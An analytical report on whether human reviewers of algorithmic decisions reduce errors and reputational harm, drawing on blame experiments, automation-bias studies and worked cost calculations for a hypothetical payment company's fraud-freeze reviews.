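Srinivasan and Abi argue that people judge a brand less harshly for an algorithm's error than for an employee's because they see less of a mind in the algorithm. They tested this with 251 participants, using a real recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated the capacity to think and act at 3.65 for an algorithm and 4.87 for employees, and responsibility for the error at 4.53 and 5.11. They rated the brand at 4.59 after the algorithm's error and 4.17 after the employees'. The difference in perceived mind accounted for only part of the effect.

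If people excuse an algorithm because it seems mindless, they should excuse it less when it seems more human. Four experiments tested this, each making the algorithm seem human in a different way. The table gives the average brand attitude.

| Failure and participants | Ordinary algorithm | More humanlike version | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses (372) | 4.25 | 3.74, with the name "Charles" | 3.63 |
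| Offensive posts on Twitter (310) | 4.76 | 4.21, with machine learning | 4.20 |
| Wrongly rejected university applicants (400) | 4.46, for misusing test scores | 3.76, for misjudging personality | 3.99 for test scores, 4.28 for personality |
| Unsuitable clothes from a personal stylist (328) | 3.82, without interaction | 3.41, with interaction | 3.37 without interaction, 3.48 with |

The advantage of having an algorithm to blame disappeared in three of the four cases and reversed in the university case, where people thought worse of a university whose algorithm misjudged applicants' personalities than of one whose employees did. The exceptions matter for the payment company because its fraud model uses machine learning. If its customers react like the participants in the Twitter experiment, a wrong freeze will make them as angry when the model is responsible as when an analyst is.

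The experiments have weaknesses. Participants who were told that an algorithm was to blame often still thought a person was behind the error. In the charity experiment, they rated how far the cause was human at 5.81 out of 7, compared with 6.29 among those told that managers were to blame. At least one number also looks wrong. In an experiment that counted how much advice 233 people gave to a website, the accepted manuscript reports averages of 3.19 and 2.49 for the two groups but an overall average of 2.52, which is impossible for groups of similar size.

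The results are also old, because the researchers collected their data before ChatGPT made conversational AI familiar to most people. Many of today's systems have names, use machine learning and chat with customers, so more of them probably fall under the exceptions.

The main finding may not apply to every customer. In a more recent experiment, *Person-Thing Orientation and Brand-Crisis*, Malika and Maheswaran (2026) gave 470 participants a press release about a defective car that blamed either an engineer or an algorithm. Participants who were more interested in other people rated the brand lower when the engineer was blamed, while those more interested in things rated it lower when the algorithm was blamed. An average across all customers can therefore hide opposite reactions, and customers who are mostly engineers might be less forgiving of a company's software errors than the 2021 results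 suggest.

### Announcing more human supervision

Organisations often respond to an algorithm's mistake by promising more human supervision, as Facebook did in 2017 after its system allowed antisemitic advertising. Srinivasan and Abi tested this response with 368 participants, again using the Fiat Chrysler recall. After reading about the error, half the participants were told that the company would increase managerial supervision of its manufacturing, and the other half that it would increase technological supervision.

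| Who made the error | Brand attitude after a promise of human supervision | Brand attitude after a promise of technological supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.13 | 4.71 |
| Employees | 4.63 | 4.15 |

After an algorithm's error, the promise of human supervision did worse by 0.58 points. This is a modest effect, about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary). After an employee's error, the promise of human supervision did better. Participants may therefore have preferred a remedy that matched the cause of the error, rather than disliked human supervision itself.

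The researchers concluded that companies should not publicise human supervision after an algorithm's error. The journal's press release, *When Algorithms Go Bad* (Weingarden), adds that such supervision "may actually be effective in fixing the algorithm". The advice concerns what to tell customers, and a company that dropped its reviewers because of it would be making a serious mistake. The advice also rests on one experiment about cars, in which nobody had a decision to appeal. If the payment company froze the accounts of half a town, its customers would probably want to hear about both the repaired rule and the people they could call.

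The supervision in the experiment came after the failure, so the experiment does not answer the main question about blame, which is how people judge a company that already had a reviewer at the time. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials handled the cases that an algorithm selected, but the government still resigned over the harm in 2021.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish applied the idea to people who work with automated systems. After an accident, the nearest human operator may take the blame even though she had little control over what happened, making the system and the organisation that built it look better than they should.

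One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Many accounts blamed the pilots, who did make mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at taking over from it.

An analyst at the payment company who has 43 seconds for each case could end up in the same position. Suppose she confirms a wrong freeze and a pensioner can't buy food over Christmas. The company can truthfully announce that an employee approved it. It may even discipline her, while the manager who gave her 1,000 cases a day gives her replacement the same number.

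Experiments offer some support for Elish's concern. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people judged a harmful mistake by a team where it was unclear who was responsible for what. They held a person more responsible if that person had worked with an AI system rather than with another person, even when they were judging themselves. In related research, people blamed the human more for the AI's mistake simply because a manual mode existed. An override button that an analyst has no time to use could therefore increase the blame she gets without making customers any safer.

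These findings concern how people divide blame between a person and a machine, not how much they blame the company. Together with the 2021 experiments, they suggest that if adding a reviewer makes the public see an algorithm's error as a human one, the company may lose the milder reaction that algorithms sometimes receive. Oversight could then increase the blame for each error that gets through, and it would have to prevent enough errors to make up for that. None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, so this remains a guess.

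The South African and Australian cases fit the idea of a moral crumple zone less well. Malatsi had the authority to order a check of the references, and a Deloitte partner can delay a report. It is unknown whether the two suspended officials had enough time and a clear instruction to check sources. If they did, holding them responsible may be fair.

### Does naming a responsible person help?

Defenders of named responsibility reply to Elish that blame can be useful. An employee who knows she will have to answer for a result has a reason to check it, whereas if nobody has to answer for it, everyone can hope that a colleague checked. Daria Hvizdalova, who leads AI adoption at the software company Make, gives a strict version of this view in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article argues that the named owner must also have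 the authority to change or suspend the AI system's work. That condition largely answers Elish's objection, but it is practitioners' opinion, not a tested result.

Emma Wiles of Boston University and her colleagues have come closer to testing this. They gave 1,261 managers and executives five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review them. They described the writer to each participant as an AI tool, a human employee called Alex, or an AI employee called Alex-3. Wiles expected the label to matter. She told HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that people blame themselves for a mistake in a spreadsheet, but might stop doing so if they called the spreadsheet Steve.

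Across all participants, labelling the AI an employee rather than a tool made little difference. But managers at companies that already treated AI as an employee checked the AI employee's documents 16% less intensively than the AI tool's, according to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026). Managers who received the AI employee's work were also 44% more likely to pass it on for another review instead of checking it themselves, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone*.

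The 16% figure deserves some caution because it comes from a subgroup, where chance results are more likely. It still fits the South African case, in which people relied on someone else's check. The experiment suggests that people may take less care when responsibility appears to lie elsewhere. It does not show that naming a responsible person improves review, because the researchers changed the name of the documents' supposed author, not the name of the person accountable for them.

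In the control group, 98% of managers asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost. A named owner who has to pay for every extra check from her own team's budget may decide not to ask for one.

### Managers disagree about who is responsible

Many companies have not settled whose name it should be. Researchers at the Wharton School, a US business school, surveyed more than 1,000 business leaders about AI agents. They asked who should answer for a serious mistake by an agent. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* gives the results:

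| Who should answer for the mistake | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The employee who used the agent | About 25% |
| That employee's manager | About 25% |
| The company's risk team | About 25% |
| The AI vendor | About 10% |
| Unsure | About 10% |

The study appeared in mid-October 2026. Its co-author Jeremy Korst said that when he asks senior leaders who is responsible, they most often answer that they have never thought about it. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?* reports his comment and describes how the surveyed managers use AI. For 48%, AI does the work but a person must approve it before it takes effect. Another 35% use AI for suggestions or drafts and leave the final decision to people, and only 17% let it act by itself with monitoring or spot checks.

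More than four in five of these managers keep a person in the process, but they disagree on whether that person is responsible for the outcome. At the payment company, the analyst might believe the risk team is responsible for the model, while the risk team believes she is responsible for every freeze she confirms. But the survey records opinions, and some companies may have written rules that their managers don't know or don't like.

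Disagreement over who is responsible becomes urgent when a mistake spreads quickly. Leeron Walter of Teramind, a company that sells employee-monitoring software, described a US retailer whose AI system sent mistaken emails about refunds and cancellations to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. An employee had made an error in the system's instructions. That employee, the manager who allowed the system to send emails without approval, and the risk team could each plausibly blame the others, but customers saw only the retailer's name.

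In a May 2026 survey of 1,001 senior IT decision-makers in the United States, three in four thought that IT leaders would have to answer if an AI agent broke company rules, exposed data or harmed a customer, more than twice the share who thought the vendor would (Estado de Minas, *Executivos de TI esperam responder por falhas de agentes de IA*, 2026). Almost a quarter expected to have to resign or step aside after a serious public incident. About six in ten said that their IT department had not formally approved most of the agents in use, so these executives may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for systems they had little control over. Workato, which commissioned the survey, sells software for controlling AI agents and benefits from such worries.

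### Annual reports and share prices

Companies treat AI as a danger to their reputations. Microsoft warned investors in August 2018 that flawed algorithms could cause "brand or reputational harm", and Google's parent company, Alphabet, gave a similar warning in February 2019. In 2025, the Conference Board, a US business research group, found that 38% of the large US companies in the S&P 500 listed reputational harm from AI among their risks. The share listing any AI risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% that year.

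The increase doesn't prove that AI has damaged more reputations, or that oversight has failed to prevent such damage. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves against shareholders who might later complain that they weren't warned. They can describe a risk in the same words whether they have excellent reviewers or none.

Share prices have the advantage of putting a number on the damage, but a fall can have more than one cause. In an event study, researchers compare how a share moved around an incident with how it would probably have moved otherwise, judging by the rest of the market. In February 2023, Alphabet lost about 100 billion dollars of its market value in one day after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. But Microsoft had just presented a rival search service, so investors may also have been reacting to the competition.

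Even a well-measured fall in share price would not show how much human reviewers protect a company's reputation. Researchers would have to compare similar incidents at companies with strong and weak oversight, and outsiders rarely know how strong a company's oversight is. They would also need to count the incidents that oversight prevented, which do not affect the share price. Some failures never become public. In the Workato survey, more than a third of executives said that their company would try to resolve a serious incident quietly. The failures that embarrassed Malatsi and Deloitte could not appear in a study of share prices, because Malatsi's government department and Deloitte, a private partnership, do not have one.

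## How often do human reviewers catch wrong decisions?

Public failures like Deloitte's don't show how often reviewers catch errors, so researchers plant errors and measure the share that reviewers catch. In the experiment closest to everyday review, doctors caught about a third of them. Other experiments measured how much a faulty system changes people's own decisions, and the results range from near-total compliance to considerable resistance. None of these experiments involved frozen bank accounts, so the payment company can treat the results as a warning but not as an estimate for its own staff.

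### Doctors who check an AI system's work

Some health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and doctors review the drafts, correct them if necessary and send them. Biro and colleagues published a simulation of this work in 2025, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 messages with AI-written replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician fixed them all. According to the medical reference service epocrates, physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

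Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

The study was small, and no real patient was waiting for an answer, which may have made the participants less careful. But more than one draft in five was faulty, so errors were common enough to keep a reader alert. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) notes that the physicians caught omissions, where the draft left out something it should have mentioned, about as often as factual errors, though omissions might seem harder to spot because they leave nothing on the page that looks wrong.

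In a second trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

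Assessors scored each physician's reasoning without knowing which group the physician was in. Physicians given faulty advice averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The group given faulty advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

These are diagnostic scores averaged over all six cases, not catch rates. Both groups received sound advice on three of the cases. If they did equally well on those, the faulty advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The comparison group also had AI help, so the trial measures how much worse physicians do with faulty advice than with sound advice. It doesn't show whether these physicians would have done better with no advice.

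An experiment published by Jabbour and colleagues in 2023 found that clinicians, who were supposed to be the safeguard against the AI model's errors, became less accurate when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Their accuracy fell below their baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

### Reviewers and biased recommendations

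Spotting a wrong diagnosis requires knowledge of one case. Spotting discrimination usually requires a view of many cases, which reviewers rarely have.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people in the United States choose job applicants to interview. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people. One applicant was plainly unqualified, and the simulated AI never recommended him. The other four were about equally qualified. Two were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant had to pick two people from one group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which group got the majority.

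Participants favoured white and non-white applicants about equally when they had no AI recommendations or even-handed ones. When the AI recommended only one group for well-paid jobs, participants favoured that group in about 90% of choices, whichever group it was. When the AI had a milder bias, modelled on real language models, it favoured white applicants for well-paid jobs about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were about 45% less likely to prefer white applicants for those jobs when the AI recommended only non-white applicants.

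The 90% figure is less alarming than it sounds because the four applicants were equally qualified. Following the AI was a harmless way to break a tie, and no single choice was a mistake a reviewer could have caught. The experiment is weak evidence of whether people would accept a recommendation for somebody obviously unsuitable, but it is better evidence about discrimination. Real shortlists contain many near-ties, and an AI system that breaks them all in the same direction can exclude a group without any recruiter making a choice she would regret.

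The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a larger experiment with professionals, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

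About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference, since the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. But even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

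But even the AI's weak influence changed who was disadvantaged. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and the generic AI led professionals to discriminate against women and Italians.

The two hiring experiments found different results on how closely people follow an AI system, probably because the tasks differed. Wilson and colleagues showed people near-identical applicants and set a short time limit. The professionals in Italy and Germany had stated their own preferences beforehand, and they saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score. Neither group of overseers removed the bias. Reviewers can override a system often and still fail to protect anyone if they do so for their own reasons.

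### Two earlier landmarks

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. It tended to gain when people alone were better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better. Losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options, as a fraud analyst does. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, looked more promising.

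An average over 106 experiments obscures large differences between them, and the standard of comparison is demanding. People with AI often did better than people alone, but not as well as the system alone. Comparing them with the system alone is still right for oversight, because if the payment company doesn't review a freeze, the freeze stands.

Trials with newer models have mostly repeated the pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises three trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In the second, GPT-4 helped physicians manage patients' care but took them more time. In the third, from 2026, AI improved physicians' diagnoses. In both the second and third trials, physicians using AI did not automatically do better than AI alone.

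*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports better results from a trial in which pathologists read samples with and without AI. In 477 of 5,264 assisted readings (9.1%), a diagnosis that had been wrong without AI was right with it. The model's suggestion was wrong in only 120 readings. People who mostly agree with a system that accurate will improve, so the trial is stronger evidence of the model's accuracy than of the reviewers' ability to catch its mistakes.

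Green's (2022) legal critique, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Green also argued that requiring oversight can make it seem acceptable to adopt a flawed algorithm, because everyone assumes a person will catch its mistakes. Green wanted agencies to show, before adopting an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and to submit that evidence to public review.

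The EU took up only part of this. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, names automation bias and no other psychological bias, but it does not require anyone to show that overseers resist it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for requiring such evidence. It also lists cases where oversight worked, including child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. Green's criticism therefore goes too far if it means that oversight never works, but it is still a good reason to demand evidence before relying on oversight.

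### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is partly a sensible habit. If 97 of 100 freezes are right, an analyst who agrees with every one is right 97% of the time, and most of her checks would find no error. But she also approves the three wrong freezes, which she was hired to catch.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a reviewer's trust in a system affects her checking. She searches only as long as it seems worthwhile, so she stops sooner when she believes errors are rarer. In the paper's example, finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average. A reviewer who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per task, but the extra repair work later brings the total loss to about 33 minutes. Her employer sees the time she saves, while the repair work often falls to someone else.

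According to the model, over-trust makes work faster but worse. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written financial briefs. When Lijo told the reviewer that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The test did not include people, so it is unknown whether they would react as sharply.

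Rare errors are also harder to notice. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it seldom appears, even if they are trying. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of the drafts, and Qazi and colleagues planted them in half of the recommendations one group received. If only 3% of freezes are wrong, an analyst who properly reviews 60 cases a day will see about two wrong ones. Her catch rate could therefore be lower than these experiments suggest, and it could fall further as the model improves and errors become rarer.

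Time pressure makes review worse, but plenty of time does not guarantee good review. The American hiring experiment set a four-minute limit to give participants about as long per CV as recruiters often take. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, about twice the six minutes that a proper review took at the payment company, and the faulty advice still misled them.

Of these causes, the experiments are least able to measure loss of skill through lack of practice, because they last an hour or so and test only the skill that people bring to them.

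Reviewers usually have an incentive to agree with the AI. If an analyst lifts a freeze and the customer turns out to be a thief, she is blamed for the loss. If she confirms a wrong freeze, she bears only part of the blame because the model made the same mistake, and she may never hear of it. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they represented their employer's perspective, and they did not express willingness to challenge its guidelines. However, pay alone does not determine whether reviewers agree. Most participants in that experiment would have earned more by agreeing with the AI, but they often disagreed anyway.

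They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Giving them feedback may not be enough. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Which remedies researchers have tested

Training is the first remedy organisations try. In the trial in Pakistan, faulty advice still misled physicians who had received 20 hours of it. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done even worse. In the American hiring experiment, some participants took a test of their unconscious associations before choosing applicants, as in some companies' bias training. Their choices of applicants who did not fit the stereotype for a job rose by about 13%, but none of the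 direct comparisons between groups was statistically significant. The test is easy to try because it took only about five minutes, but it would be unwise to depend on it.

A more demanding remedy is to have reviewers form their own judgement before they see the system's. This should help in principle, because a reviewer who has written down "innocent holiday purchase" has their own view to weigh against a fraud score of 97. The 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tested AI as the first opinion in one workflow and as the second opinion in another. Both workflows improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but *AI Consilium* does not report that either was clearly better. The case for judging first therefore rests more on reasoning than on trial results.

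A reviewer who judges a case before seeing the system's answer does the whole job herself, so the system saves her little or no time. Editing an AI's work can also take up the time saved. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 patient-doctor conversations, which concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies. To limit the extra work, the payment company could ask for an independent judgement only on accounts that receive wages, or on a random tenth of cases as a check on the rest.

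The best direct evidence for a remedy comes from a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a rating of each recommendation, produced by three other AI models and shown as a number and a traffic light. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

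That interval is wide enough that the benefit could be trivial or large. The trial tested both cues together, so it doesn't show which one helped. The company would also have to pay for three more models to assess each case. Reviewers who learn to trust a green light will probably look less closely when the light is wrong.

Another approach, called selective prediction, is to hide the system's output when the system is unsure, so that the reviewer has to think for herself. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, cases in which a person overlooks a problem that is there. For fraud analysts, a false negative means reopening a thief's account. A company that adopts the method should decide beforehand how many false negatives it will accept.

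A second AI system can also check for errors, but it may often miss omitted facts. Fox and colleagues tested AI checkers on notes of medical consultations, each of which had a flawed and an intact version. The checkers were fairly good at telling which version contained an added or altered fact, but they did little better than chance when the flaw was a missing fact. Results improved when the checker first listed every fact from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note. Even so, the more sensitive of the researchers' two methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised a false alarm on 6.2% of the intact ones.

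Drawing on the Joint Research Centre's own study, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends moving from individual checks to an integrated system, with clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of outcomes, and data that show decision-makers their own performance and possible biases. The experiment did not test any of these proposals, but they are sensible, and monitoring outcomes would at least reveal patterns that nobody sees in a single case.

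### When does review reduce errors?

Reviewers also create errors when they override correct decisions. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), physicians assessing one model's output trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. The damage from wrong overrides depends on how often the system is right.

Suppose the payment company improves its model so that only 3% of freezes are wrong, down from 10% in the earlier example. Of 10,000 freezes, or ten days' worth, 300 are wrong and 9,700 are right. Reviewers check them all and lift 60% of the wrong ones, which is 180. They also lift 2% of the right ones, which releases 194 fraudsters. After review, the company has 120 wrong freezes and 194 wrong releases, for a total of 314 errors, compared with 300 before review.

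Most managers would be pleased with reviewers who catch 60% of errors and make a mistake on only one correct freeze in fifty. Here they make matters slightly worse, because there are 32 times as many right freezes to spoil as wrong ones to fix. Review lowers the number of errors only if

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × wrong override rate.

The left side is 0.03 × 0.60 = 0.018, and the right side is 0.97 × 0.02 = 0.0194. To break even, these reviewers would need a catch rate of about 65% or a wrong override rate of about 1.9%.

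By the same inequality, review reduces errors only when the model's error rate is above the wrong override rate divided by the sum of the catch rate and the wrong override rate. For these reviewers, that threshold is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 3.2%. With the old model, which made 1,000 wrong freezes in 10,000, they would have cut the errors to 580. If they caught only a third of errors, as the physicians who checked patient messages did, the threshold would be 5.7%. If a company improves its model but doesn't change its review process, review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes without the company noticing.

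### What a review is worth

Wrongly freezing a customer and releasing a fraudster are rarely equally bad, but an error count treats them as if they were, so the next step is to put a price on each. The prices here are invented. An uncorrected wrongful freeze costs €500 in compensation, complaints and lost business, a released fraudster costs €200, and a review costs €3 (six minutes at €30 an hour). The company can review every freeze or only the 2,000 (20%) that look most likely to be wrong, which we assume contain 70% of the errors.

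| | Review all 10,000 | Review the riskiest 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong freezes among those reviewed | 300 | 210 |
| Wrong freezes lifted | 180 | 126 |
| Fraudsters released | 194 | about 36 |
| Savings from lifted freezes | €90,000 | €63,000 |
| Cost of released fraudsters | €38,800 | about €7,200 |
| Cost of reviews | €30,000 | €6,000 |
| Net gain compared with no review | €21,200 | about €49,800 |
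| Errors left | 314 | about 210 |

Reviewing every freeze now saves money, even though it increases the number of errors, because it replaces expensive errors with cheaper ones. Reviewing only a fifth of the freezes saves more than twice as much, because the other 8,000 contain only 90 errors and reviewing them loses about €28,600. At these prices, a review is worth its cost only if the freeze has more than about a 2.3% chance of being wrong.

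The €500 is the least certain number in the table, since nobody knows exactly what it costs to lock someone out of an account. Lijo suggests calculating the threshold at which the decision changes instead of relying on such a guess. In Lijo's example, an AI tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, so it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. For the payment company, reviewing the riskiest fifth is worthwhile if a wrongful freeze costs more than about €104, and reviewing everything becomes the better choice only above roughly €1,030. Managers who disagree about whether the true cost is €300 or €800 can therefore still agree to review the riskiest fifth.

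The calculation leaves out the customer's loss, among other things. The €500 is the company's loss, and someone who is evicted loses far more. If the company used the customer's loss instead, the price could easily exceed €1,030, and reviewing everything would then be the best option in the table. The average also hides differences between people. The 90 unreviewed errors may fall mostly on one group, such as recent immigrants whose spending the model classifies as unusual, and that would be a discrimination problem however small the number.

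The table also assumes that reviewers perform equally well on every kind of case. They would probably catch more errors in the riskiest fifth, where about one freeze in ten is wrong, because they would expect to find some. But those may also be the cases where guilty and innocent account holders are hardest to tell apart. Fraudsters may also learn which freezes nobody reviews. The calculation includes only frozen accounts, so it leaves out fraudsters the model never flagged.

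The 70% is an assumption that the company would have to confirm with random reviews. Showing that errors are rare enough to stop checking also takes many audits. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate is below about 0.85%, and a company would need to audit 352 cases in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that its rate is that low.

### Why override rates and review times mislead

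Companies usually already know how often their reviewers override the system and how long they take. Neither figure shows whether the overrides are right. The reviewers in the example lift 374 of 10,000 freezes, an override rate of 3.7%. Two other teams could have the same rate with different accuracy.

| Reviewers | Wrong freezes lifted | Right freezes lifted | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team in the example | 180 | 194 | 314 |
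| A much better team | 290 | 84 | 94 |
| People who pick freezes at random | 11 | 363 | 652 |

A manager who saw only the 3.7% override rate could not tell the best of these teams from one that overrode decisions at random. A change in the rate is just as ambiguous. If it falls from 3.7% to 2%, the model may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped reading. Setting a target for overrides would be worse still, because reviewers could meet it by lifting a few freezes at random every day.

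Review times can reveal reviews that were impossibly short, but a long review was not necessarily careful. A tired analyst may look at a case for five minutes and then agree with the model. If the company required at least three minutes per case, some analysts would open the case, answer an email and then click "confirm".

### How to test a team with planted errors

The payment company can measure its catch rate with the researchers' method, which airport security also uses when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. The company would take old cases in which a customer whose account was frozen turned out to be innocent, change the names and dates, and mix them into the queue. The test accounts do not exist, so no real customer loses access to money. The reviewers should know that they are being tested, but not which cases are tests.

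Suppose the company plants 60 wrong freezes over ten days and the reviewers lift 42, a catch rate of 70%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval (the range of true catch rates reasonably compatible with this result) is wide, running from roughly 57% to 80%. It includes the example's break-even catch rate of about 65%, so the company still can't be sure that reviewing everything reduces its errors. Four times as many planted cases with the same catch rate would narrow the interval to about 64% to 75%, which would still barely include the break-even rate.

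Results for individual reviewers are even less certain. If an analyst caught 21 of 30 planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would run from about 52% to 83%, so managers should not use such results to rank colleagues or set bonuses.

To measure the wrong override rate, the company should also plant some correct freezes, taken from confirmed fraud, and count how many the reviewers lift. This requires more cases because the rate is low. If reviewers lift 6 of 300, the estimate is 2%, with an interval of about 1% to 4%. Reviewing all 10,000 freezes in the example would reduce the total number of errors if the rate were 1%, but would add many if it were 4%.

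How the company plants the errors affects the result. If it put all 60 into one day's queue, reviewers would see far more wrong freezes than usual and become more alert, so the measured catch rate would be too high. Spread over ten days, the planted errors add only 0.6 percentage points to the usual 3%. They should also cover the different kinds of mistakes the model makes. A team might catch nearly every wrong freeze triggered by a holiday purchase but miss nearly every one triggered by a customer's new phone, and an average catch rate of 70% would hide that.

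Old cases have a weakness that is hard to fix, because the company only knows about the wrong freezes that somebody discovered, usually after the customer complained and could prove their innocence. If a wrongly frozen customer gave up and opened an account elsewhere, the freeze is still recorded as fraud, so the company can't plant it as an error. It may even plant some of these freezes as correct decisions, and then mark down an analyst who recognises that one was wrong.

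## How does oversight work in security operations?

The payment company's fraud model is usually right, so the people who review its freezes look for a few mistakes. The people who protect the company's computers have the opposite problem, because their software warns them of possible break-ins all day and nearly all the warnings are false. An analyst who dismissed every warning would almost always be right, but she would miss every intruder.

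Large organisations often have a security operations centre, a team that watches networks and computers for signs of attack. In *CORTEX*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025) describe centres that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which only a small fraction come from genuine attacks. Some of these researchers work for a security vendor, but analysts in other studies also complain of too many alerts. Analysts who ignore a real alert may give an intruder time to copy customers' data, but if they act on a false one, they may disconnect the server that processes card payments and cause an outage.

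### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the payment company's systems record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 20 of them are part of attacks. The company's detector is good, flagging 95% of the malicious events and only one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. Each day it will raise 19 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alerts are real.

In general,

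share of alerts that are real = (attack rate × detection rate) ÷ (attack rate × detection rate + (1 − attack rate) × false alarm rate).

The attack rate here is only 0.00002, so most alerts come from harmless events. Even if the detector caught every malicious event, only 20 of its 1,020 alerts would be real, or about 2%. Halving the false alarm rate helps more, but it raises the share of real alerts to only 3.7%. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 53,000 harmless events.

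At ten minutes each, these alerts would take about 170 hours of work a day. If the company made the detector stricter and that reduced the false alerts to 100 and the true ones to 12, about 11% would be real, and analysts could review them all in 19 hours. But the detector would now miss eight malicious events a day instead of one. Those misses would matter less if other alerts revealed the same attacks, since an intruder often leaves more than one trace.

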